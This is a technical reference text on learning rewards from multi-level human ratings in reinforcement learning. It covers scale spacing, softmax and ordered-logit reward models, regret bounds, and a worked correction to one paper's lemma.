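Economists have argued about this problem in surveys that ask people whether they are, for example, "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average without strong assumptions about how happiness is distributed. If both distributions are normal, for instance, the ranking is secure only when their variances are exactly equal. Otherwise, as Bond and Lang explain in their working paper, the cumulative distributions cross, and some stretching of the scale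 reverses the ranking.

A reply, *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, argues that such reversals require people to use the scale very non-linearly, while the evidence suggests they use it roughly linearly. If people who score robots do the same, equal spacing may be a reasonable approximation, at least when two policies' averages are far apart. Equal spacing is harder to defend if the bottom level includes outcomes that differ as much in severity as a dropped book and a broken arm.

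Researchers who evaluate computer-written text rarely justify the assumption that the steps of a rating scale are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales made this assumption, and only one of them gave a reason. They also show that rounding can reverse a ranking even when the steps are equal. Suppose a labeller rounds every fractional quality up to the next whole number. If all of one system's texts have quality 2.1, their average score is 3. If half of another system's texts have quality 2.0 and half 3.0, their average score is 2.5. The second system scores lower, although its true average quality is 2.5 and the first system's is 2.1. Rounding can reverse a ranking only when the true averages are less than one level apart, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that new systems often improve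 on old ones by only a little.

A rating scale also cuts off extreme values, since a film that gets the top score of 5 may deserve a 7. Davenport and colleagues converted each 1-to-5 film rating to a single bit and found that their method made better predictions from these bits than a standard method made from the full ratings. Their method models how a latent value turns into a label, while the standard method treats each rating as a measurement of that value.

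An algorithm can use only the order of the levels, so that nobody has to choose how far apart they are. In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) rank each action by the probability that it leads to a better level than another available action, counting ties as half. This did about as well as ordinary numerical rewards on several standard test problems. One reason they give for the approach is that averages allow trade-offs people may reject, such as letting several cured patients make up for one death.

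Their probability measure does not rule out that trade-off. A treatment that kills one patient in ten and does better than the alternative for the other nine would win with a probability of 0.9. To prevent this, the designer has to add a rule that the agent must avoid the lowest level, an option Zap and colleagues mention.

### What absolute and pairwise feedback can each express

Comparisons don't measure behaviour against a standard, so a labeller cannot use them to say, in the words of White and colleagues, "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" An agent trained on comparisons may therefore settle on the best of several poor behaviours. A tie shows only that two attempts are about equally good, while two scores of "good" also show that neither attempt needs much improvement.

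Comparisons are more useful between attempts at the same level, such as a crooked pile and a neat one that both count as successes. A longer scale leaves fewer such ties, but a direct comparison can still separate two attempts that both get the top score. A project could define its standard with a success label on every attempt and use comparisons only to rank the attempts that meet it.

Neither kind of judgement automatically shows which risks are worth taking. Suppose policy A's attempts in the earlier example had quality 0.9 instead of 0.6. The order of the three possible outcomes would stay the same, but A would now have a higher mean than B, 0.90 against 0.72. As Skalse and colleagues point out, order alone is therefore not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Scores can help only if their spacing reflects what the outcomes are worth.

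Training a language model involves similar trade-offs between prompts. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a serious medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only which answer people prefer can always identify the best model. They propose asking how much people would pay for an improvement, because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, which isn't necessarily true of scores of 5 and 1.

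A model trained on comparisons may still come close to the best one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews work on distortion, which measures how much of the average benefit to people can be lost because a system learns only from comparisons. When each person contributes one comparison and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to how consistently people choose the option they value more. This fits the point about noise, since more consistent choices give less evidence of how much people care.

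Another option is to ask people to compare whole policies, including their risks. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between probability distributions over trajectories determine the returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, which is enough to choose policies by average return. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried a similar method with stories from human writers and four sizes of the language model GPT-3. They asked people to read examples from two sources and say how likely they were to prefer one source to the other. The answers recovered all five expected rankings, while average scores on a five-point scale recovered two. The expected rankings rested partly on an assumption that people prefer larger models' stories, and the experiment did not test whether unequal spacing between the scale's points caused the difference.

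### Episodes whose value depends on history

An episode's value is not always the sum of separate rewards for its steps. Suppose the robot should nudge its finished pile exactly once to check that it is stable, and that a nudge leaves no visible trace. If each nudge earns a reward of r, two nudges earn 2r, so no value of r makes one nudge better than both none and two. A person who watches the whole episode can still label one nudge "yes" and none or two "no", or give the three cases different scores.

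In reinforcement learning, a reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current step. Chatterji and colleagues do not assume that their yes/no labels come from a Markovian reward, and Elahi and colleagues extend this approach to K levels. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) also give the agent one score per episode, but they define it as the sum of Markovian step rewards, so it cannot express the rule about nudging.

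Designers can sometimes check whether they need more than step rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes a procedure that takes a desired ordering of policies and finds a Markovian reward that produces it or reports that none exists. If none exists, the designer can add memory to the state, such as a count of nudges, or learn from judgements of whole episodes.

Even if the labels express a rule about history, the reward model may be unable to learn it. Chatterji and colleagues describe each trajectory with a list of numbers and model the probability of a "yes" as depending on a weighted sum of them. If the list records only which action the robot took in which state at each step, the weighted sum has the same problem as the step rewards. The list would need an entry for whether the robot nudged the pile exactly once.

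To maximise its success rate, a robot may need to remember how well it has done so far, even when quality adds up over the steps. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and the robot has one action left. The safe action adds 0.1 to the quality, while the risky one adds or subtracts 0.4 with equal probability. A robot that has reached 0.6 should take the safe action, because it is then certain to pass. A robot at 0.2 should take the risk, because the safe action leaves it at 0.3 and the risky one gives it a 50% chance of reaching 0.6. If the goal were mean quality, the safe action would be better in both cases, and the robot would not need this memory.

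This makes the best policy harder to compute. Chatterji and colleagues need extra assumptions to find an efficient algorithm, and its regret guarantee is somewhat weaker. Elahi and colleagues limit their search in practice to policies without memory, which may exclude the best one. Du and colleagues avoid the difficulty by maximising the expected sum of step rewards, but this rules out goals that depend on history.

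## How is a softmax model fitted to scores with several levels?

Elahi and colleagues build a reward model from multi-level scores by predicting how likely a labeller is to give each score. The agent produces a trajectory, a labeller scores it from 0 to K−1, and the algorithm refits the model to all the scores so far. The agent then changes its policy to increase the predicted score, and the cycle repeats.

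### A probability for each level

The model describes a trajectory τ by a list of d numbers, its feature vector φ(τ), which the designer chooses. For a book-stacking robot, the features might be the height of the pile and how well the edges line up. Each level i has its own weight vector wᵢ, with one weight per feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the level's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

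$$P(y = i \mid \tau) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} e^{w_j \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

The Bradley-Terry model has the same softmax form, but its options are two trajectories, and a single reward function rates both. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends it to human rankings of several answers, again with one weight vector for all of them. Elahi and colleagues' model considers only one trajectory. Its options are the possible scores, and each score has its own weights.

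Suppose a labeller gives 0 for no pile, 1 for a crooked pile and 2 for a neat one. A trajectory has features of 0.6 for height and 0.8 for alignment. If the weights are (0, 0) for level 0, (1, 0.5) for level 1 and (1, 1.75) for level 2, its logits are 0, 1 and 2.

| Level | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability | Gradient factor if the labeller gives a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
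| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The reward for the trajectory is its expected score, the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} i \, P(y = i \mid \tau)$$

In the example this is about 1.58. A designer who doesn't want equally spaced levels can replace the numbers 0, 1 and 2 with others after fitting the model, without collecting new labels.

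### Learning from one score

As with the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is the negative log-likelihood, here averaged over all scored trajectories. If the labeller gives the example trajectory a score of 1, its term in the average is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41.

The gradient shows how the loss changes with each weight. For one trajectory, the gradient with respect to level i's weights is

$$\left( P(y = i \mid \tau) - \mathbb{1}[y = i] \right) \phi(\tau)$$

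where the second term in the brackets is 1 for the level the labeller chose and 0 for every other level. The last column of the table gives the values in the brackets. The algorithm moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the logit of level 1 rises and the other two fall. With a step size of 1, the logits become −0.09, 1.76 and 1.33. The probability of a 1 rises from 0.24 to 0.55, and the expected score falls from 1.58 to 1.27.

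This kind of loss is convex, meaning that no local minimum is worse than the best one, so small steps downhill eventually reach the best fit. The algorithm also limits the length of the combined weight vector to a constant B.

The factor for level 2 would have been 0.67 even if the labeller had given a 0. The penalty for confidence in a 2 is the same whether the true score is one level away or two, because a softmax model, unlike an ordered model, ignores the order of the levels.

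### The bonus and the policy update

An agent that relies on its early estimates may abandon a good behaviour because of one or two unlucky scores. Elahi et al. and Chatterji et al. both address this with optimism. They add a bonus to the predicted reward to allow for the uncertainty of the estimate, though their bonuses work quite differently.

Chatterji and colleagues' bonus is larger for trajectories whose features the agent has rarely seen. Suppose each trajectory has two features, and the agent has produced 99 trajectories with (1, 0) and none with (0, 1). If κ, a constant in their formula, has a typical value of 5, the unfamiliar trajectory receives a bonus about 4.6 times as large as the familiar one, so the agent has a reason to try the unfamiliar one.

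Elahi and colleagues add the same bonus to every trajectory's reward and cap the total at the highest score, K−1. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the bonus can affect the agent only through the cap. In their experiments, the bonus after n episodes is 10/√n. With four levels, this exceeds the cap of 3 for the first 11 episodes, so all trajectories have the same reward. After 100 episodes the bonus is 1, and all trajectories with a predicted score above 2 are still tied. The agent is then indifferent among these trajectories, and nothing directs it towards unfamiliar ones.

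A bonus makes sense only if the agent can collect more labels, but many projects, particularly for language models, train on a fixed dataset. Zhu and colleagues show that an agent that follows the best-fitting reward can then do badly however large the dataset, because the fitted reward may be too high for an option that the data hardly cover. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty gives nearly the best possible guarantee in their setting, provided the data cover the good options well enough.

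To improve the policy, Elahi and colleagues use REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward of the trajectories that contain them. The policy has a number θ for each action in each state, and a second softmax turns these numbers into the probabilities of the actions. For a trajectory with reward R that contains action a in state s, the update pushes the number for action a′ in that state by

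$$R \times \left( \mathbb{1}[a' = a] - \pi(a' \mid s) \right)$$

where π(a′ | s) is the current probability of a′. Suppose the robot can move left or right with equal probability, and it goes left in a trajectory with a predicted score of 1.58. The update pushes the number for "left" up by 0.79 and the number for "right" down by 0.79, before scaling by the step size. If going right leads to a trajectory with a score of 0.2, the push towards "right" is only 0.1. Over many sampled trajectories, the actions that lead to higher scores win. The algorithm samples these trajectories from a simulation, which is possible because Elahi and colleagues assume that the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions. No labeller has to score them.

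### The two-level case

With K = 2, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of level 1's logit gives

$$P(y = 1 \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 - w_0) \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

With two levels, the softmax model is Chatterji and colleagues' logistic model, with the difference w₁ − w₀ as its single weight vector. The expected score is then the probability of a "yes", so the goal in both papers is to maximise the success rate.

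Both papers also prove an upper limit on regret, the total reward lost while learning. Apart from logarithmic factors, both limits grow with the square root of the number of episodes N. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly doubles the limit, and the average loss per episode must shrink towards zero as N grows.

| | Chatterji and colleagues | Elahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 2 | K |
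| How the environment responds to actions | The agent learns it | The agent knows it |
| Bonus | Larger for unfamiliar features | Equal for all trajectories |
| Assumes the data cover all features | No, for the main result | Yes |
| Growth of the limit with B | About e^(B/2) | e^(8B) |

For K = 2, the constant B limits the difference between the two weight vectors in the same way in both papers, so the last row is a fair comparison. At B = 3, the exponential factor is about 4.5 in the binary result and 26 billion in the multi-level one. Even the mild preferences in the worked example require a B of at least 3, because Elahi and colleagues assume that no level's weight vector is longer than B/K and no feature vector is longer than 1.

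A larger B also means more consistent labellers, because longer weight vectors push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Both guarantees are therefore weakest for the most consistent labellers. Labels that almost never vary contain little information about the exact size of the weights, which is also why noise can help to reveal degrees of quality.

### Weights that the scores cannot determine

With two levels, only the difference between w₀ and w₁ matters, so the softmax model has more weights than it needs. The same is true for any K, and this undermines a step in Elahi and colleagues' theory. The derivation, the repairs and the two further corrections below are original to this reference.

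Add the same vector u to every level's weights. Each logit rises by u · φ(τ), so the factor e^(u · φ(τ)) appears in every term of the softmax formula and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{(w_i + u) \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{\sum_j e^{(w_j + u) \cdot \phi(\tau)}} = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

No number of scores can distinguish the two sets of weights. Yet Lemma 1 in the paper states that the fitted weights approach the true ones. It relies on a matrix Σ, built from the observed trajectories, whose smallest eigenvalue must be greater than zero. An eigenvalue measures how strongly the data constrain the weights in one direction, and zero means no constraint at all. If v is any change to the weights, with the part vᵢ applying to level i, the matrix satisfies

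$$v^\top \Sigma v = \frac{1}{nK^2} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{j} \sum_{l} \left( v_j \cdot \phi(\tau_t) - v_l \cdot \phi(\tau_t) \right)^2$$

When every vᵢ equals u, every term in this sum is zero. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero for every dataset, and the lemma's error limit, which divides by that eigenvalue, is never finite. Elahi and colleagues suggest a penalty on large weights in case the matrix is not invertible, but the matrix is never invertible.

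The problem disappears if the weights have to sum to zero across the levels. This excludes no predictions, because subtracting the average weight vector from every level leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the logits 0, 1 and 2 become −1, 0 and 1. For changes that respect the constraint, the formula above simplifies to

$$v^\top \Sigma v = \frac{2}{K} \sum_{j} v_j^\top A \, v_j, \qquad A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \phi(\tau_t)\phi(\tau_t)^\top$$

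The smallest relevant eigenvalue is then 2/K times the smallest eigenvalue of A, which is positive if the observed trajectories vary in all d features. Zhu and colleagues impose a similar zero-sum constraint on their single weight vector for the same reason. Their error measure also ignores directions that the data do not determine. Elahi and colleagues suggest a penalty that has the same effect as the constraint, because it favours the shortest of all equivalent sets of weights, which sums to zero.

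The regret result needs two more corrections. First, it uses the smallest eigenvalue over all episodes, including the first, when the agent has seen only one trajectory, which covers at most one direction. The guarantee should start only once the trajectories cover all the features. Second, the proof of Lemma 1 gives a bound on the squared error of the weights, which is later used as a bound on the error itself. With the square restored, the argument shows that the error shrinks as n^(-1/4) rather than n^(-1/2) and that regret grows as N^(3/4), which is still slow enough for the average loss to vanish. A standard argument based on the gradient of the loss at the true weights recovers the faster rate, so the general conclusion that the agent learns still holds.

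### More levels and the regret limit

The main term of the limit is proportional to K(ln K + 2B)/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue. If B is 3 and λ stays the same, going from two levels to five makes the term 2.8 times as large. Part of the increase is only a change of units, since the highest score rises from 1 to 4. Relative to the highest score, the limit falls by 29%. In the repaired version, though, λ shrinks in proportion to 2/K, so the limit relative to the highest score rises by 78%.

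None of these figures shows that an agent learns faster or slower from five levels than from two. An upper limit only bounds the regret under the assumptions, and a better proof might lower it. The theorem supports the claim that an agent can learn from multi-level scores. The claim that it learns faster from them needs other evidence, such as the calculation of Fisher information or an experiment that compares the scales directly.

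A drawback of adding levels is that the model has more weights to learn. With seven features, a binary model has seven weights, while a softmax model has 21 with four levels and 35 with six, after removing the redundant ones. Each score mainly provides evidence about the level the labeller chose and the levels to which the model gave high probability, so the weights for a rarely used level will be poorly determined.

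### Experiments in a grid world

Elahi and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation, with an agent that moves on an 8-by-8 grid for 50 steps. It must collect three coins and then reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous cell. The agent moves in the intended direction 91% of the time and in each of the other three directions 3% of the time. The seven features of a trajectory are the agent's final distances to the goal and the dangerous cell, whether it ended at each of them, and whether it picked up each coin.

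Elahi and colleagues simulated the scores for these trajectories rather than collecting them from people. They wrote a rule that gives 0 for ending in danger, an extra level for each coin, and the highest level for collecting every coin and reaching the goal. They then fitted softmax weights to the rule and drew the scores at random from the resulting model, so the simulated labeller behaved exactly as the algorithm assumes.

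They ran the experiment with four levels and with six, for 6,000 episodes each, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They report that the agent learned an optimal policy in both cases. At five seconds per score, a person would need more than eight hours to supply all 6,000 scores, for a task with only 64 cells.

The experiments also tested what happens when the model is wrong, by replacing some of the scores with random ones, with all levels equally likely. More noise made learning slower. This is a fairly gentle test, because the noise affects all trajectories alike. With 10% noise and four levels, scored 0 to 3, a trajectory with expected score R has an average observed score of 0.9R + 0.15. This leaves the order of the trajectories unchanged, so an agent with enough labels can still find the same best policy. A labeller who consistently overlooked a torn book cover would change the order,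 and more labels would not correct that.

The main experiments don't compare multi-level with binary feedback, because they include no agent trained on binary labels. The runs with four and six levels both use the multi-level method. Elahi and colleagues also say that K-level feedback is easier for people to provide, but experiments with a simulated labeller can't test this.

### Why assume a softmax?

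Softmax models are easy to fit, but they may not describe people accurately. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have offered several deeper reasons for using them. Pitis (2026) reviews many of these in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* and adds a new one.

The oldest comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative probability of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. This condition is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose also that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, and call that ratio ψ(d) for a difference of d. With three options, the ratio of the first to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the second multiplied by the ratio of the second to the third, so

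$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, which give the softmax model. The argument depends on a third option to link the other two. Pitis points out that with only two options, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the condition. The condition therefore gives no reason to prefer the logistic curve for yes/no labels over, say, one based on the normal distribution.

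Another argument starts from random utility, the idea that a person perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks the one that seems best. Pitis cites a proof by Yellott (1977) that with at least three options and independent errors from the same distribution, independence of irrelevant alternatives holds only when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. Gumbel errors lead to the softmax model.

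Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the model from satisficing, the idea that people settle for good enough rather than searching for the best. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by a fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice would do so, and Jeon and colleagues select the one with the highest entropy because it adds no further assumptions. That pattern is

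$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta r(c)}$$

where r(c) is the reward of option c and β is the rationality parameter. For options worth 0, 1 and 2 and an average shortfall of 0.42, β is about 1 and the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, as in the worked example. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choice settles on the best option.

The economists Matejka and McKay (2015), whose work Pitis also summarises, model people who could learn exactly what each option is worth, but for whom attention takes effort. If the effort is proportional to the information they take in, measured as mutual information, their best strategy produces softmax probabilities. These probabilities still favour options that looked attractive from the start.

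Pitis's own argument is about how an artificial agent ought to choose. It combines the usual axioms for decisions under risk with Luce's condition and a requirement that the agent be more likely to choose better options. It also assumes that how often the agent chooses an option depends only on how much value would be lost by removing that option. Together, these assumptions imply that the agent must use softmax probabilities and value having a choice for its own sake. Pitis acknowledges that this result depends heavily on the assumption about lost value.

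### The rationality parameter

Elahi and colleagues' formula contains no β because scaling the weight vectors has the same effect as changing β. Multiplying all the weights in the example by 10 gives logits of 0, 10 and 20, so the labeller would nearly always give a 2. As Pitis notes, choices determine only the product of β and the reward's scale, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged.

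The value of β matters once something else fixes the scale of the reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They estimated β by asking for feedback on four rewards already given to the learner, with five queries for each. In simulated grid worlds, the learner then did about as well as one given the true β. Assuming β = 1 worked much worse when the simulated people made many errors.

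Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative. The model gives this mistake a probability of 0.27 with β = 1, but only 0.0067 with β = 5, so at the higher value the learner treats the choice as strong evidence that the chosen option was better. If β is too low, the learner draws weaker conclusions than it could, but further feedback can make up for that.

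The same issue arises if a project combines quick yes/no labels with detailed scores. If people's scores are more erratic than their yes/no answers, a single β for both would overstate the reliability of the scores and understate that of the answers. Jeon and colleagues suggest giving each type of feedback its own β when fitting a common reward. Ghosal and colleagues did not test their calibration method on scores, but it could work there too. Labellers would score trajectories by a known rule, such as one point for each book stacked, and their errors would show how reliably they use the scale.

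### Choosing a score and choosing an outcome

All of these arguments concern people or agents who choose between things that have value for them. A labeller does not gain less by giving a failed attempt a 0 than by giving it a 4. The choice depends on how well the score fits the attempt, so the logit of a level has to represent that fit rather than the quality of the attempt.

Jeon and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this problem for yes/no feedback, which is to interpret reward as a choice of the robot's actual trajectory and punishment as a choice of the trajectory the person expected. The probability of reward is then a logistic function of the difference in quality between the two trajectories. This fits the finding that people judge a virtual dog partly by what they have come to expect. But the interpretation has no obvious extension to intermediate scores, because a labeller who gives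 2 out of 4 is not choosing either trajectory over the other.

The satisficing argument carries over if labellers try to give accurate scores. Suppose an attempt has latent quality q on the same scale as the scores, and the cost of giving score i is the squared error (i − q)². Maximum entropy then gives

$$P(y = i) \propto e^{-\beta (i - q)^2} \propto e^{2\beta q i - \beta i^2}$$

because the term that contains only q² is the same for every level and cancels. This is a softmax model, but a much more restricted one than Elahi and colleagues'. All the levels share one quality q, so the model needs a single weight vector for the features instead of one per level. Their model can represent this pattern if a constant is among the features. It can also represent patterns that make little sense for a rating scale, such as a labeller who becomes more likely to give both the lowest and the highest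 score as the pile gets taller.

The argument that attention takes effort also applies here. A labeller who watches closely can find the right score, but one who doesn't will fall back on habit, for example by giving most attempts a 3. A constant feature lets the softmax model include such habits by making some levels more likely than others regardless of the attempt. The argument still holds only if the labeller cares about accuracy and uses attention efficiently.

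Random utility fits ratings poorly because it assumes an independent error for each option. When someone scores an attempt, most of the error probably comes from a single impression of that attempt. If the camera angle makes a crooked pile look straight, a 3 and a 4 both seem more fitting, and a 0 and a 1 less so. The errors for neighbouring levels are therefore correlated. Pitis's axioms don't help either, since they describe how an agent should choose among actions rather than how people behave.

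### Splitting a level

Luce's condition fails when two options are close substitutes. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. A softmax gives the ten paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability and the other answer 9%, although the eleven answers express only two different ideas.

Neighbouring levels on a rating scale are close substitutes too. Suppose a labeller calls an attempt "bad" 40% of the time and "good" 60% of the time, and the designer then splits the upper level by adding "very good". Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, "good" must remain 1.5 times as likely as "bad". If "very good" fits the attempt as well as "good" does, the probabilities must become 25% for "bad", 37.5% for "good" and 37.5% for "very good".

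| Level | Two levels | Three levels, if the condition holds | Three levels, a plausible labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Good | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| Very good | – | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Under the condition, adding a level to the form is enough to raise the chance that the attempt is rated at least "good" from 60% to 75%. A real labeller would more likely divide the original 60% between the two upper levels and call the attempt "bad" as often as before. "Good" would then be less likely than "bad", which violates the condition.

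A softmax model can still fit the third column, because each level has its own weights and refitting them to scores on the new scale can reproduce the new probabilities for this attempt. But the old weights for "good" and "bad" are no longer valid, so a project that changes its scale halfway through cannot keep them and only add weights for the new level. It could check for the problem by asking people to rate the same attempts on both scales and comparing the ratio of "good" to "bad" ratings.

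If scores on a three-level scale follow the softmax model, yes/no labels made by merging the top two levels generally don't follow the logistic model. In the worked example, the log-odds of a score of at least 1 are ln(2.72 + 7.39), or 2.31. Halving all the features would halve the log-odds to 1.16 in Chatterji and colleagues' logistic model, but would lower them only to 1.47 in the merged softmax model. So the two models can't both be exactly right for a person who answers yes/no questions by mentally merging the levels of a longer scale.

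Economists handle substitutes with a nested logit, which models a choice in two steps: first a group of similar options, then one option within that group. "Good" and "very good" could form such a group. On a longer scale, though, separate groups can't capture each level's resemblance to both its neighbours. For example, grouping 2 with 3 would separate 2 from 1.

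## How can a model use the order of the levels?

A softmax model with separate weights for each level has no built-in order that places a score of 3 between 2 and 4, so shuffling the numbers on the scale would not change how well it fits the scores. It has to learn the order from the data, and it needs more parameters to do so. In the six-level experiment of Elahi and colleagues, which has seven features, the softmax model has 42 weights, of which the scores can determine 35. An ordered logit for the same data has 12 parameters, made up of seven feature weights and five thresholds between the levels.

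### One quality and several thresholds

The ordered logit assumes that a labeller forms a single impression of an attempt, equal to its latent quality q plus a random error. The thresholds θ₁ to θ_{K−1} cut the range of impressions into K intervals, and the labeller reports the interval that contains the impression. The Fisher information calculation used the same picture with normally distributed errors, which gives a model called the ordered probit. In the ordered logit, the errors follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails. An impression then falls below a threshold θ with probability F(θ − q), where F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so

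$$P(y = i) = F(\theta_{i+1} - q) - F(\theta_i - q)$$

with θ₀ = −∞ and θ_K = +∞. The quality q can be a weighted sum of features or the output of a neural network.

Suppose the thresholds on the three-level scale for book stacking are −1 and 1, and an attempt has quality 0.5. The impression falls below −1 with probability F(−1.5), or 0.18, and below 1 with probability F(0.5), or 0.62. The three scores therefore have probabilities of 0.18, 0.44 and 0.38. If the quality rises to 1.5, the probabilities become 0.08, 0.30 and 0.62.

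The model also solves two problems that the softmax has when the rating scale changes. Splitting "good" into "good" and "very good" adds a threshold but doesn't change the probability of "bad", as we would expect with a real labeller. Merging levels removes a threshold, and if only one threshold remains, the model becomes a logistic model for yes/no labels with the same feature weights. A project could therefore fit a single measure of quality to yes/no labels and detailed scores together, provided people answer both kinds of question from the same impression and with equally large errors.

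### Fitting the thresholds

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets out two ways to learn the weights and thresholds from scores. The first minimises the negative log-likelihood, as for the softmax. For the ordered logit, the gradient pushes the estimated quality up by the probability of all lower scores minus the probability of all higher ones. A score of 0 for the attempt above pushes the quality down by 0.44 + 0.38 = 0.82, while a score of 1 pushes it down by only 0.20.

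The second method, the all-threshold loss, turns each score into K−1 yes/no labels, one per threshold. A score of 1 means "above the first threshold" and "not above the second". The loss is the sum of the labels' logistic losses. Its push on the quality equals the score minus the expected score, which is 1.20 in this example.

| Score given | Negative log-likelihood | Push on quality | All-threshold loss | Push on quality |
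|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | −0.82 | 2.18 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.20 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +0.62 | 1.18 | +0.80 |

If the ordered logit describes the labeller correctly, the likelihood and the all-threshold loss lead to the same weights and thresholds once there is enough data. However, a mistaken label can affect training more under the all-threshold loss. With K levels, the gradient with respect to the model's score can approach K−1 in size under that loss, but never exceeds 1 under the likelihood. If a labeller accidentally clicks 0 instead of 4 on a five-level scale, the gradient can therefore be up to four times as large under the all-threshold loss.

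*On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (2014) traces the ordered logit to McCullagh (1980) and the name "all-threshold" to Rennie and Srebro (2005). The immediate-threshold loss, an alternative, counts only the thresholds on either side of the chosen level. Afsharrad and colleagues left it out of their work because it had done worse than the all-threshold loss in Rennie and Srebro's experiments.

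Both methods need a limit on the size of the parameters. If a fit already places every attempt inside the interval for its score, multiplying all the qualities and thresholds by 2 keeps each attempt in its interval and moves it further from the edges, which lowers the loss. For example, with thresholds of −1 and 1, an attempt of quality 0 gets a score of 1 with probability 0.46. Doubling the thresholds raises this to 0.76. The parameters can therefore grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this for graded preferences, and the same argument applies to single attempts. A penalty on large values prevents this growth.

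### Features that affect only some levels

In the ordered logit, the log-odds of a score of at least i are q − θᵢ. A feature that raises the quality q therefore raises the log-odds at every threshold by the same amount, which is why statisticians also call this the proportional odds model. Real features may not behave like this. For example, lining up the edges of the books could make a crooked pile neat without making it less likely to topple.

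Suppose flush edges raise the log-odds of a 2 by 1.5 and leave the chance of a 0 unchanged. For the attempt with quality 0.5, the true probability of a 2 rises from 0.38 to 0.73, and the probability of a 0 stays at 0.18. An ordered logit has only one weight for the edges. With a weight of 1.5, it predicts the chance of a 2 correctly but puts the chance of a 0 at 0.05. With a weight of 0, it predicts the chance of a 0 correctly but misses the effect on neatness. The fitted weight will fall between these values, and collecting more scores won't remove the error. An agent trained on such a model could tidy the edges when it should be steadying the pile.

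The designer can give each threshold its own feature weights, which makes the model a generalised ordered logit. With seven features and six levels, this model has 40 parameters, so most of the reduction in parameters is lost. It can also produce impossible predictions. Suppose flush edges raised the log-odds of "at least 2" by 3 instead of 1.5. The predicted probability of "at least 2" would be 0.92 and that of "at least 1" would be 0.82, so a score of exactly 1 would have a probability of −0.11.

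*Continuously Generalized Ordinal Regression for Linear and Deep Models* (2022) proposes a compromise between the data efficiency of the ordinary model and the expressiveness of the generalised one. On two small example datasets, the fitted boundaries between levels changed greatly with the choice of loss, even though the levels were ordered. A designer who suspects that only one feature needs a different weight at each boundary could let just that feature's weight vary, which adds four parameters to the original 12.

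### A softmax with equal steps

The adjacent-categories logit is both an ordered model and a softmax. It assumes that the choice between two neighbouring scores depends on one quality:

$$\ln \frac{P(y = i)}{P(y = i-1)} = q - \theta_i$$

Adding these steps gives level i a logit of iq − (θ₁ + … + θᵢ). If q is the weighted sum w · φ(τ), the model is a softmax whose feature weights are 0, w, 2w, 3w and so on, with a separate constant for each level. In the example with seven features and six levels, it has 12 parameters, the same number as the ordered logit.

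The threshold θᵢ is now the quality at which scores i−1 and i are equally likely. With thresholds of −1 and 1 and a quality of 0.5, the logits are 0, 1.5 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.12, 0.55 and 0.33. These differ from the ordered logit's probabilities, but *Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem* (2024) notes that the two models are similar when the thresholds are evenly spaced. The labeller in the discussion of satisficing, who tries to minimise squared error, follows an adjacent-categories logit with thresholds halfway between the scores.

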